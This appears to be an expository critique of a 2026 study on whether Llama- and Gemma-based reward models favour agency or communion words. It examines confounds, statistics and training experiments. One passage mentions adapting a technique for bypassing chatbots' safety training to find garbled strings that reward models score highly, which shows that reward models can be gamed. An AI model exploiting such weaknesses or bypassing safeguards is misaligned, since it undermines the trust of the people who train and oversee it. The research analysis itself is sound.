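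Pleasantness is therefore a more serious confound than word frequency. Unless the two word lists are matched on pleasantness, a general liking for pleasant words looks like a preference for communion. The judges who built the Big Two dictionaries selected words for their psychological content and did not match the lists on pleasantness. This may not matter much when counting words in job advertisements, but it matters a great deal when asking a judge which words are best. The low correlation with frequency is only partly reassuring, because Abele and colleagues studied trait adjectives, while "love" and "freedom" are nouns.

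A further problem arises when a researcher keeps only the nouns on each list because the question asks for a thing. Dropping verbs such as "achieve" while keeping nouns such as "achievement" removes much of what makes language agentic. Pietraszkiewicz and Formanowicz (2023), in *Verbs are associated with agency*, found that people rate verbs as more agentic than nouns. They also found that in large collections of text, verb use rose with the use of agentic words but not communal words. The communion list probably loses less, so the two shortened lists may no longer represent their concepts equally well.

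Christian and colleagues also used the second *Moral Foundations Dictionary*, which has separate lists for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Moral psychologists compiled the original to study moral language in texts such as sermons, and Jeremy Frimer published the second, an extended and validated version, in 2020. For each foundation, the dictionary lists "virtue" words, such as "obedience" and "tradition" for authority, and "vice" words for violating it. The dictionary partly overlaps with communion, because "fair", "just" and "caring" are all communion adjectives in the six-country study. If reward models had the same structure as human self-ratings, those that favoured communion words should also tend to favour words for fairness.

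### Writing a word and rating one

A dictionary score is the percentage of words in a text that appear on the dictionary's list. A 200-word job advertisement with six agentic words scores 3% for agency. The writer chose every word in the text, and the score depends heavily on the topic. "I have no friends left" counts as communal because it contains "friends". The program also doesn't detect irony, and it counts "strong" the same way in "a strong man" and "a strong wind".

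A reward model doesn't write words but scores words that someone else supplies. In people, how often someone writes a word can easily differ from how highly they rate it. A retired soldier might consider peace the greatest thing in the world and still write mostly about war. Evidence that word counts measure the content of texts therefore doesn't show that ratings of the same words measure the rater's values.

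The sorting of words does carry over. Trained judges used the meanings of words to assign "friends" to communion and "success" to agency. The concept claim needs this kind of judgement because it requires a measure of how communal a response is. The sorting is less informative about full responses, where a word's meaning depends on the sentence. A newer tool, BERTAgent, uses a language model to estimate agency in whole passages. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) reports that it outperforms earlier methods. However, BERTAgent's developers generated its training examples from existing agency dictionaries, so it may have inherited the dictionaries' definitions of agency.

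Researchers could use the dictionaries the way psychologists validated them by applying them to language models, which, unlike reward models, produce text. They could train two language models against different reward models, have both answer the same questions, and count the listed words in the answers. The counts would describe the answers, as they describe job advertisements, without requiring any claim about what the reward models value.

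### What "freedom" measures

Christian and colleagues count "freedom" as an agency word, with good reason. One of the definitions quoted in *The Big Two* describes agency as striving to be independent. The six-country data also support a link between agency and autonomy. In the three countries where Abele and colleagues measured both, agentic traits correlated more strongly with seeing oneself as separate from others (0.41 to 0.52) than with agentic values such as power and influence (0.26 to 0.32).

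Independence is only a marginal part of agency. Of the 16 agency adjectives that people rated, "independent" had the weakest loading on the agency factor, at 0.42, compared with 0.69 for "self-confident". The research on BERTAgent defines agency as the capacity to set goals and to plan and achieve them. Freedom is different, because a prisoner may be highly capable and determined, and a free person may have no plans.

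"Freedom" is also a political word. De Raad and colleagues mention individualism and liberalism as forms that the agentic dimension takes in other disciplines, so the political sense has some connection to agency. But someone who answers "freedom" may be thinking of elections or the end of slavery. People usually fight for that kind of freedom together, so national liberation, for example, is arguably as communal as it is agentic.

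A one-word answer gives no context to decide between these senses, but a researcher can look at related words:

- If a reward model favours agency in general, it should also rank "success", "ability" and "ambition" highly.
- If it favours autonomy, "independence" and "choice" should rise with "freedom", while "success" need not.
- If it favours a political ideal, "liberty", "democracy" and "rights" should rise.

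Until someone makes this comparison, autonomy seems the safest interpretation of a high score for "freedom", though this is still a guess. The score for this one word is not enough to conclude that a reward model favours ambition or competence.

### The closest human task

Of the measures psychologists have used for agency and communion, a values questionnaire comes closest to what a reward model does. Abele and colleagues asked people to rate how important 20 values were to them, including "power", "achievement", "trust" and "harmony", on a seven-point scale. Like a reward model, the respondents evaluated words that someone else had chosen. The main difference is that they judged each word's importance to themselves, whereas a reward model scores a word as an answer to someone's question.

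An even closer task would give people the same prompt that the reward model receives, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and ask which of two words is the better answer. People produce preference data the same way. The researcher would need separate ratings of what the words mean. *The NRC Words or Warmth (WoW) Lexicon* (Mohammad, 2025) provides crowd ratings of about 31,000 English terms for sociability and trust, which together cover most of communion. For competence, it uses dominance ratings, which suit "power" better than "freedom".

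Let *C* be how communal a word is and *V* how pleasant it is, both on standardized scales. A simple model of person *p* choosing between two words is

$$P_p(w_1 \succ w_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\,b_p(C_1 - C_2) + d_p(V_1 - V_2)\,]}}$$

where *b_p* is the person's leaning towards communal words and *d_p* is their liking for pleasant ones. Suppose one word is a point higher on both scales. Someone with *b* = 1 and *d* = 1 picks it 88% of the time, and so does someone with *b* = 0 and *d* = 2, who has no leaning towards communion at all. If the words are equally pleasant and still differ by a point on communion, the first person picks the more communal word 73% of the time and the second only 50%.

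The researcher could then check whether people with a high *b_p* also score high on communal values in the questionnaire and whether their friends describe them as warm. If the choices predicted the values but not the warmth, the task would measure what people value but not what they are like. A reward model could choose between the same pairs, and its *b* could then be compared with a known range of human results.

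## How released reward models rank agency and communion words

For their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues had ten released reward models score the Big Two words (agency and communion), which is close to this task. The difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models looks solid for these ten, but it is much less clear what the two groups differ in.

### Scoring a whole vocabulary

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or other short strings. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3, so a researcher can try every possible one-token answer to a question. Christian and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 and called it exhaustive token search.

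The researcher puts the question in the user's turn of a conversation and a single token in the assistant's turn, then runs the reward model to get a score. The researcher repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and sorts the tokens by score. The search has to stop at one token because the number of possible answers grows so quickly with length. Gemma's vocabulary allows more than 65 billion two-token answers.

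The method always finds the highest- and lowest-scoring answers of that length, including ones nobody would think to try. One Gemma-based model gave a very high score to "sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. It ranked words for violence and cruelty lowest. The Llama-based model from the same developer ranked mostly fragments of code lowest.

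Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, although the question was only about the greatest thing. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words turn up unusually often in the unsafe or rejected responses in preference data. If so, a word's score partly reflects the kinds of responses it appeared in during training. The communion word "friends", for example, might also score well because it tends to appear in warm, polite responses that people preferred for other reasons.

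The ten models came from RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. Nine were in the top twenty in January 2025, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters.

### Ten models and 54 versions of one question

For the 2026 study, the researchers kept the same ten models, six built from Llama and four from Gemma. They wrote 27 positive prompts by combining three adjectives ("greatest", "best", "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word. They wrote 27 negative prompts the same way, with "worst", "most terrible" and "most bad". This is a good check on phrasing, but all 54 prompts ask for the best or worst thing there is, and none asks what makes a good job or what to tell a friend who is moving away.

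The paper is inconsistent about how many words it used for the 54 prompts. The researchers completed the word beginnings in the Big Two dictionaries by hand, which gave 963 words, including 162 nouns. An appendix says they used all 963 words for data from full-vocabulary searches and only the 162 nouns for the 54 prompts. The main text, however, describes the 54-prompt data as 263 words scored by ten models, and the paper doesn't explain the other 101. A separate analysis of the base models used the 82 lower-case nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. The discrepancy probably doesn't change the result, since the researchers found similar patterns when they included verbs and adjectives, but anyone repeating the study would need to know which words to use.

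For each model and prompt, the researchers took the median rank of the agency words and the median rank of the communion words. (The median is the rank of the word in the middle of its group.) They analysed the medians with a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that allows for the fact that results from the same reward model resemble one another. Let *G* be the median rank of the agency words minus the median rank of the communion words, where rank 1 is the top. A high *G* means that communion words rank nearer the top. The main test concerned the quantity

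$$I = \left[G_{\text{Gemma}}^{+} - G_{\text{Llama}}^{+}\right] - \left[G_{\text{Gemma}}^{-} - G_{\text{Llama}}^{-}\right]$$

where + stands for positive prompts and − for negative ones. This is a three-way interaction, because it depends on the word category, the base model and the direction of the prompt together.

It was clearly different from zero (*p* < 0.0001). On positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success", "skills" and "capability" higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked "love", "friends" and "relationships" higher. When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal is the most persuasive part of the result. A model that gave "friends" a high score whatever the question would not produce it. (The same study found differences on the moral-foundations lists, but several of those did not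 reverse.)

The difference was modest. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, was between 0.40 and 0.43. The researchers call this a medium effect, although the usual benchmarks are 0.2 for small and 0.5 for medium. If the results in both groups follow bell curves, a *d* of 0.4 means a randomly chosen Gemma result is more communal than a randomly chosen Llama result about 61% of the time.

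The follow-up tests reshuffle the data many times and check how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. There are only 210 ways to divide ten models into a group of four and a group of six, so reshuffling whole models could never give a *p*-value below 1/210, or about 0.005. The published values are below 0.0001, so they must come from reshuffling something smaller, probably the 270 combinations of model and prompt on each side. But 27 paraphrases of one question put to the same model are far from 27 independent observations, so the tests are strong evidence that these ten models differ and much weaker evidence about Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models in general.

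Model size is also confounded with model family. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while all the Llama-based ones have 8 billion or 3 billion. The fairest comparison is between the matched pair discussed at the start, which have 2 and 3 billion parameters.

### What the top ten contains

Christian and colleagues also looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens for each model, since training pushes a language model towards the answers that score best. They report that the top ten for Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion tokens and no agency tokens, while the top ten for Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion tokens and 2.33 agency tokens.

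The researchers do not say which prompt they used, but the 2025 paper lists the top tokens for the "greatest thing" prompt among those in both vocabularies. The table below counts "love", "harmony" and "compassion" as communion and "freedom" and "opportunity" as agency, following the researchers' examples.

| Reward model | Spellings of "love" | Other communion tokens | Agency tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
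| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The recalculated communion averages match the published figures of 5 and 3.67, but the agency average for the Llama-based models does not match. These six models have seven agency tokens in total, or 1.17 per model. The published figure of 2.33 is seven divided by three, the number of Llama-based models that have any agency tokens. The other three have none, and neither do the Gemma-based models.

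The five communion tokens in each Gemma-based model's top ten are also variants of a single word, "love", that differ only in capitalisation or in whether a space comes first. If each word counts once, every Gemma-based model has one communion word in its top ten, and the Llama-based models average 1.33. The 2026 paper gives "harmony" and "compassion" as examples of what Gemma-based models favour, but in this table they appear only in the results for a Llama-based model.

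In five of the six Llama-based models, some spelling of "love" ranked above every agency token. The exception was GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the model that preferred "freedom". It accounted for four of the seven agency tokens, whereas GRM-Llama3-8B, from the same developer, ranked "LOVE" first and had no agency tokens in its top ten.

The result for medians still holds, because a median barely moves when one word goes from tenth place to first. "Love" alone can't produce a difference in the median rank of dozens of words. The difference between the families seems to lie mostly in the middle of the list, among words like "skills" and "relationships". That is better evidence for a broad leaning than the top ten is, but it is less relevant to what a language model will end up saying, if training mainly rewards the highest-scoring answers.

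### Pleasantness and frequency

Apart from "love", the Gemma-based models' top tens contain twenty tokens. Twelve are spellings of "joy", "happiness" or "bliss", and none are about friends, family or belonging. Someone who saw only these lists would probably conclude that the models score words for pleasant feelings highly.

All reward models seem to give higher scores to emotionally positive words, to some extent, when the prompt is positive. In 2025 Christian and colleagues compared the scores from ten models with two standard lists that psychologists use to classify words as emotionally positive or negative. Positive words scored higher on the positive prompts, largely consistently across the models. The scores also distinguished more sharply between degrees of pleasantness than between degrees of unpleasantness in eight models for the "greatest" prompt and nine for the "best" prompt.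 On the "worst thing" prompt, negative words scored higher, and five models distinguished more sharply among the unpleasant words.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. The researchers took word frequencies from the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken English, and then repeated the analysis while holding pleasantness constant.

| Prompt | Models in which common words score higher | The same, holding pleasantness constant |
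|---|---|---|
| "greatest thing" | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| "best thing" | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| "worst thing" | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

After adjusting for pleasantness, the frequency effect survives for the negative prompt, as the researchers emphasize, but nearly disappears for "best". Much of the apparent preference for common words under positive prompts may therefore be a preference for pleasant words, which tend to be common. Some of the drop could also come from a smaller sample, since the adjusted analysis can only use words with pleasantness ratings.

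A bias can explain why two families differ if it is stronger in one family and the two word lists differ on the property it responds to, but not if all ten models share it equally. The 2026 paper doesn't describe matching the agency and communion lists on pleasantness or frequency, or adjusting for either. Abele and colleagues found that communal trait adjectives tend to be more pleasant than agentic ones.

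The reversal on negative prompts helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose the score of word *y* from model *m* is

$$r_m(x,y) = a_m(x) + s(x)\left[b_m C(y) + d_m V(y)\right] + g_m F(y) + \text{other effects}$$

Here *C* is how communal the word is, *V* is how pleasant it is and *F* is how common it is. The term *s(x)* is +1 when the question asks for the greatest thing and −1 when it asks for the worst. Subtracting the average agency word from the average communion word gives the communion advantage in that model:

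$$\Delta_m(x) = s(x)\left[b_m\,\Delta C + d_m\,\Delta V\right] + g_m\,\Delta F$$

Word frequency is a poor explanation of the main result, because the frequency term has the same sign under both kinds of prompt. If Gemma-based models simply favored common words, and communion words were more common, those words would gain in the Gemma-based models whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, but the researchers found the opposite.

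Pleasantness passes the same test easily. Set *b* to zero, so that neither family has any leaning towards communion. Let communion words be half a point more pleasant than agency words on average, and let *d* be 2 for Gemma-based models and 1 for Llama-based ones. The communion advantage is then 1.0 against 0.5 on positive prompts, and −1.0 against −0.5 on negative prompts. Gemma-based models would rank communion words higher as answers to "the greatest thing" and lower as answers to "the worst thing", which is exactly the pattern in the data. (Since the study used ranks, what matters is how strong the effect of pleasantness is relative to everything else that moves a model's scores.)

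Another set of rankings in the 2025 paper makes the pleasantness account more plausible. The researchers subtracted each token's score for "worst thing" from its score for "best thing", which removes whatever makes a token score well on any question. On this measure, the Llama-based model that had put "freedom" first ranked "kindness" first, "home" second and "freedom" third. Its top twenty also included "loyalty", "warmth" and "family". GRM-Llama3-8B ranked "pizza" first, which is hard to classify as an agency word.

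The word "success" is some evidence against the pleasantness explanation. It is very pleasant, probably more so than "relationships", yet it is among the agency words that the Llama-based models ranked higher than the Gemma-based ones did. If pleasantness alone explained the difference, "success" should rank at least as high in the Gemma-based models. One example can't settle the matter, but a word-by-word analysis could, if the researchers added the pleasantness ratings from their earlier study to the regression and checked how much of the three-way interaction remained. Without that analysis, pleasantness remains a plausible alternative explanation.

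### Ranks that have to trade off

In the 54-prompt analysis, the researchers scored only the listed words, so a word's rank is apparently its position among those words and not among the whole vocabulary. The two categories therefore have to trade off, as they do in any list that contains nothing else. In a list of *n* words, with *n_A* agency words whose average rank is *R_A* and *n_C* communion words whose average rank is *R_C*,

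$$n_A R_A + n_C R_C = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

If half of the 162 nouns are agency words and half are communion words, the two average ranks must add up to 163, whatever the model's scores are. For example, if the communion words have an average rank of 70, the agency words have an average rank of 93. The medians are less strictly linked, because words can change places without affecting the middle of either group, but a large shift in one median will nearly always go with an opposite shift in the other.

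Christian and colleagues describe a robust preference for agency in Llama-based models and a corresponding one for communion in Gemma-based models. With ranks of this kind, both descriptions refer to the same result. Llama-based models might score agency words unusually high while the two families treat communion words alike, or the whole difference might come from how Gemma-based models score communion words. The ranks would look much the same in either case.

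The data therefore can't show whether agency and communion are separate dimensions in reward models. Some reward models might score both kinds of word well above neutral words, and others might score neither above them, but a ranking of only agency and communion words wouldn't show this difference.

Ranking the words against a broader set, such as a few hundred neutral nouns or the full vocabulary, would solve this problem. The researchers did return to the full-vocabulary data from 2025, which covers the same ten models, and saw the same tendencies, with agency words higher in Llama-based models and communion words higher in Gemma-based ones. That analysis used only two prompts and left out words longer than one token, and the researchers say it had too little data for statistical inference. It is still the more informative design for testing whether agency and communion are independent,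 because one category can rise without forcing the other down.

### Tokenizers and one-word answers

The two families use different tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens, and their vocabularies share only about 85,500 tokens. Only 82 of the 162 nouns are single tokens in both vocabularies when written in lower case. The other 80 have to be split or spelled differently in at least one family. Common words usually get their own token and rarer words get split, so tokenization can reintroduce the influence of word frequency.

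Christian and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons across tokenizers need care, but reply that the results hold across 54 prompts and that longer answers show the same patterns. Testing many prompts doesn't really address the problem, since the words split in the same places under every prompt. The reversal between the "greatest" and "worst" prompts is a better defence, because if splitting a word simply lowered its score, it would do so under both. Repeating the main analysis with the 82 shared nouns would be a more direct check and would take little extra work.

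The second part of the reply rests on searches in the 2025 paper for longer answers that score highly. Christian and colleagues adapted a technique for bypassing chatbots' safety training. The program starts with a string, such as a row of x's, and uses the reward model's gradients to suggest tokens to swap. It keeps making swaps that raise the score, without changing the string's length.

The highest-scoring two- and three-token answers to the "greatest thing" question were "LOVE" and "LIFE" with some formatting marks around them. A longer search ended in a garbled line about "authentic Love" that scored 9.68. Another search started from a sentence saying there is no objectively best thing. It ended in an equally garbled line about the question being subjective, which scored almost as high, at 9.34.

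These searches show that "love" can still score well in a longer answer. But the published searches appear to involve a single Gemma-based model, so they can't show that the difference between Gemma- and Llama-based models extends beyond one-word answers. The 2025 paper describes the searches as a proof of concept and the 2026 paper calls them preliminary evidence, and both descriptions seem about right.

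One-word answers are also unlike most of what a reward model scores in training. In the 2025 paper, reward models often ranked ungrammatical answers highly, for example "miraculous" above "miracle". A single word's score may reflect how the model handles unusual input as much as how it scores ordinary advice. This is the main reason the ranking result doesn't establish the claim about concepts.

The 2026 paper makes the stronger claim that the bias shows up in the behaviour of language models trained with these reward models. Its evidence at this point is the top-ten counts, and the researchers did not train language models against the ten reward models to check. The 2025 paper more cautiously noted that nobody yet knew how such scores interact with the original language model and with the penalty for straying from it.

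### How much the base model explains

The two papers also give rather different impressions of how much the base model matters overall. In 2025, Christian and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a correlation for rankings, to measure how similarly each pair of models ranked the tokens. They then tried to predict this similarity from whether the two models shared a base, whether they shared a developer, and how close they were in size and on the RewardBench leaderboard.

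Each of the four factors predicted similarity on its own. When the researchers combined them, closeness on the leaderboard accounted for almost all of the explanatory power. In the final regression, its coefficient was 0.69, against 0.05 for sharing a base model, and the two together explained 80% of the variance. The researchers still concluded that the base model made a difference beyond leaderboard position, though its *p*-value in the four-way comparison was between 0.05 and 0.10.

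The 2026 paper summarizes this work differently, saying that base model choice could account for over a quarter of the variance (*R*² = 0.27). That figure isn't in the text of the 2025 paper and most likely comes from the regression with base model as the only predictor. If so, both figures can be correct, but the later summary leaves out that a competing predictor accounted for most of the effect.

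The base model could still matter substantially. The three large Gemma-based models ranked 2, 3 and 5 on the leaderboard, and the Llama-based models ranked between 10 and 20. Because models with similar ranks usually shared a base, a regression on ten models can't cleanly separate leaderboard rank from base model.

The leaderboard measure is also odd. It is one divided by one plus the difference in rank, so it is 0.5 for neighbours, about 0.1 for models ten places apart, and 1 only when a model is compared with itself. The paper does not say whether the regression excluded these self-comparisons, in which the similarity is perfect by definition. If it included them, they would account for a good part of the 80%. Either way, these figures describe agreement over tens of thousands of tokens, including bits of code and punctuation, and don't measure how much the base model affects agency and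 communion.

### Models from 2024

All ten reward models, and the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models they are built on, date from 2024. Their RewardBench rankings held up fairly well between January and September 2025, with the highest-placed model slipping from second to third and the lowest from 31st to 40th. But a developer choosing a base model at the end of 2026 can't assume that newer versions of Llama or Gemma lean the same way.

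Some problems with reward models have clearly outlasted that generation. In 2026, *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art. It found persistent biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as biases towards the styles of particular language models. The word rankings may therefore also reflect a reward model's preference for answers that sound like its own base model. However, the study did not examine agency or communion, so it does not test the ten-model result.

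Christian and colleagues presented their paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. No independent team seems to have published a replication or a detailed reply since the paper appeared in January. A replication would not be hard, because the code is public and the method needs only a word list and access to the models. The most useful replication would test reward models released since 2024, match the agency and communion words on pleasantness, and rank them against neutral words.

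## Experiments that trace and change the difference

The ten released reward models differ in size, developer and preference data as well as base model, so their rankings can't show what causes the difference between the two families. In the rest of their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues look for the same difference in the base models, then train their own reward models to see whether preference data remove it.

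### The difference in the base models

A language model assigns a probability to "love" as the next word after a question, rather than a score. Christian and colleagues collected these probabilities from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B under the same 54 prompts, for the 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. On questions about the best thing, Llama ranked the agency nouns higher than Gemma did and the communion nouns lower. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing, as it had in the reward models.

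They tested this three-way interaction with an analysis of variance, whose *F* statistic compares the variation an effect explains with the variation left over. *F* was 58.3 for the instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained to answer requests, and 43.2 for the pretrained versions, which had only learned to predict text (*p* < 0.001 for both). The interaction therefore explains about 22% of the variation that the other effects leave unexplained in the instruction-tuned versions, and about 17% in the pretrained versions.

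The pretrained result is more informative because it shows that the difference existed before these models were taught to answer as assistants. Instruction tuning therefore can't be its only source.

The tests have 208 residual degrees of freedom, which matches 54 prompts, two models and two word categories (216 medians minus eight estimated averages). They apparently treat each prompt as a separate observation but include only one model from each family. The result should therefore hold for other wordings of the question, but the *F* values can't show whether it holds for other models in the two families.

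A model's probability for a word measures how often text like its training text continues with that word, rather than a value. If Gemma's training text contained more song lyrics and greeting cards, "love" would become a more likely answer even if the model had no general preference for communal content. The difference appears in pretrained models too, which if anything makes this explanation more plausible. Many stock phrases together could shift even the median ranks.

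### Treating two models as a reward

Christian and colleagues also compare the base models in a way that produces something like a reward score. Suppose a developer starts with a language model π₁ and trains it against a reward *r*, with a penalty of strength β for straying from the start. The best possible result is a model π₂ with

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_1(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

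where *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where *c(x)* is the familiar constant that depends only on the prompt. The formula works for any two models that give every answer some probability. Nobody trained Gemma into Llama, but the log ratio shows which answers a reward would have had to favour to do so. This is an implicit reward.

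In practice the raw ratio gives misleading results for rare tokens. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| | "Freedom" | A stray fragment of code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's probability, *p* | 0.10 | 0.000000000001 |
| Llama's probability, *q* | 0.40 | 0.000000001 |
| Log ratio, log *q* − log *p* | 1.39 | 6.91 |
| Average probability, (*p* + *q*)/2 | 0.25 | 0.0000000005 |
| Weighted score | 0.35 | 0.0000000035 |

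By the raw ratio, the fragment looks five times as important as "Freedom", although Llama would produce it once in a billion answers. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, and call the result the mixture-weighted log ratio. A token now gets a large score only if at least one model is likely to say it. (The weighted score is no longer a reward in the strict sense, because training Gemma against it would not produce Llama.)

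On the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the token "Freedom" most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B, with a score of 0.504. A pair of asterisks, which Gemma uses to begin bold text, had the lowest score, followed by "Love" at −0.386. The researchers suggest that agency versus communion may be among the largest differences between the two models.

That suggestion is based mostly on these two words. The sixth token on Llama's side, "Friend", scores 0.061, which is further from zero than the −0.026 for "Connection" on Gemma's side. "Har" and "Un" also score well for Llama and could be the beginnings of "Harmony" and "Unity".

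The researchers repeated the comparison for every pairing of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens. This is good evidence that the contrast between these two words reflects a difference between the model families, not just between two small models. However, the 21 results are far from independent because they come from one prompt and ten models.

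The gap also widened with model size. The researchers take this as a sign that the effect grows, but larger Gemma models may simply be more certain of their usual answer. Against the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, "Freedom" scored 0.504, 0.830 and 1.294 as the Gemma model grew from 2 to 9 to 27 billion parameters. Llama's probability for "Freedom" is the same in all three comparisons, so only Gemma's can have changed. If Llama's is 35%, for example, a fall in Gemma's from 2% to 0.02% would raise the score from 0.53 to 1.31, although Gemma would hardly ever answer "Freedom" in either case.

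### Training reward models from two starting points

The best causal evidence in the paper comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves, because they could change only the base model. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used two preference datasets with no overlap, Skywork (about 77,000 pairs) and Unified Feedback (subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs). Each model went through its data twice.

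| Reward models compared | Preference pairs | Difference in agency and communion ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma, Skywork | 77,000 | Narrows early, then persists |
| Llama and Gemma, Unified Feedback | 13,000 to 53,000 | Persists, but shrinks with more data |
| Llama and Gemma, Unified Feedback | 106,000 | Closes, or nearly |
| Qwen with Llama or Gemma | Up to 106,000 | Persists |
| Llama and Gemma, released GRM models | Over 630,000 | Persists and is large |

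In the Skywork runs, the researchers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps. The difference was widest in the first copy, narrowed over the first four, and then stayed roughly constant to the end.

With Unified Feedback, overcoming the difference took about 100,000 pairs. Runs with more pairs also trained for longer, from about 1,600 steps in the smallest run to about 13,000 in the largest, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. The Skywork runs suggest that extra steps alone would not be enough, because the ranks had mostly settled long before training ended.

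The large gap after more than 630,000 pairs appears in the GRM reward models, which include the two that preferred "Love" and "Freedom". Their developers used an unusual training method that keeps the part of the base model that predicts words and penalizes changes that would damage it. Christian and colleagues say this may also preserve the base model's leanings. The most striking example in this literature therefore comes from a kind of training that probably exaggerates the base model's influence.

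The results for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, are harder to explain. The Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its distance from the Llama-based one did not shrink during the Skywork run and may have grown. The gap should have narrowed if reward models simply inherited a leaning from their base model and preference data then weakened it. A widening gap would mean that the same preference pairs change reward models in different directions depending on where they start.

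Each point in these results appears to come from a single training run, so we can't tell how much the gap would vary by chance. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a more careful design to study cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question frames a choice. They trained two pretrained models on each other's instruction data as well as their own, and repeated every combination with three random seeds. Across 32 biases, models that shared a pretrained model resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data. This makes it more credible that base models have a lasting effect in general, though the evidence concerns irrational choices by language models, not reward model scores.

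### The words that moved

Christian and colleagues also looked at which agency and communion words changed rank most during the Skywork runs. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model came to score "compromises", "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower.

These examples suggest that the difference isn't only about pleasantness, since "compromises" isn't an especially pleasant word. But all six communion words among them are plural and all three agency words are singular, so the same words would move in the same directions if training had changed how each model scores plural answers to a question that asks for one thing. The analysis included only words from the two lists, so it can't show whether unrelated plurals such as "tables" and "rivers" moved too. Adding a few hundred neutral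 nouns, half of them plural, would settle this.

The top-ranked tokens also look different from what the family labels suggest. At the end of the Skywork runs, the Llama-based model's top five included "LOVE", ".SUCCESS" and "LIFE". The Gemma-based model's were spellings of "Wonder" and "sonder", plus "Possibility". The top five for the Qwen-based model, supposedly the most communal of the three, were "Create", "Learning", "help", "Creators" and a fragment of "merchantability", a word from software licences. Judging by these tokens alone, a reader would probably conclude that the Llama-based model is the one that prefers love.

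### Why preference data might leave a leaning alone

Christian and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates value biases that preference training can't readily overcome. Another explanation is that the preference data contained little information about agency and communion. In the simplified picture used earlier, *b* is the weight a reward model gives to communal content and *C* is how communal a response is. For one pair, with *P* the probability the model gave to the chosen response, training pushes *b* by an amount proportional to

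$$(1 - P)\,\bigl(C_{\text{chosen}} - C_{\text{rejected}}\bigr)$$

If the two responses in a pair are equally communal, the push on *b* is zero, no matter how wrong the model was. If the chosen response is more communal in half the pairs and less communal in the other half, the pushes tend to cancel out. Training on a hundred thousand pairs about Python and holiday plans could therefore leave *b* almost unchanged.

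In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found something similar in language models. They asked 550 questions on topics such as immigration and measured values as the shares of answers that were supportive, opposed or neutral. Training on example answers changed these shares quickly. Later training on two standard preference datasets mostly changed them little, though one method raised support on climate change by as much as 27 percentage points. The chosen and rejected answers in these datasets differed mainly in style, such as length and tone, and seldom in stance.

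The researchers then built about 9,500 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model, raised support on immigration by 53 points when the supporting answers were the preferred ones. So values that look deeply rooted under ordinary preference data can move a long way with fewer than 10,000 pairs that are actually about them. (Training against a reward model built from the same pairs barely moved the stances, because the penalty for straying held the language model in place. A leaning in a reward model may not always get through to the language model.)

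If this carries over to reward models, "durable" is too strong a word for the inherited difference. Training on a few thousand pairs of responses that differ mainly in communal content might remove it. Nobody seems to have tried this with agency and communion.

### What changing the base model can show

Reward models trained from different base models, on the same data with the same settings, rank the listed words differently. Apart from chance, only the base model could have caused this, so the training runs establish most of the word-list claim, at least for these base models and prompts.

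Attributing the difference to the base model still leaves several possible causes, because Gemma and Llama differ in training text, architecture, size, vocabulary and instruction tuning. The pretrained results rule out only the explanation that instruction tuning is the whole cause. Isolating the effect of the training text would require pretraining the same network on two different collections of text, which Itzhak and colleagues consider too expensive to be realistic.

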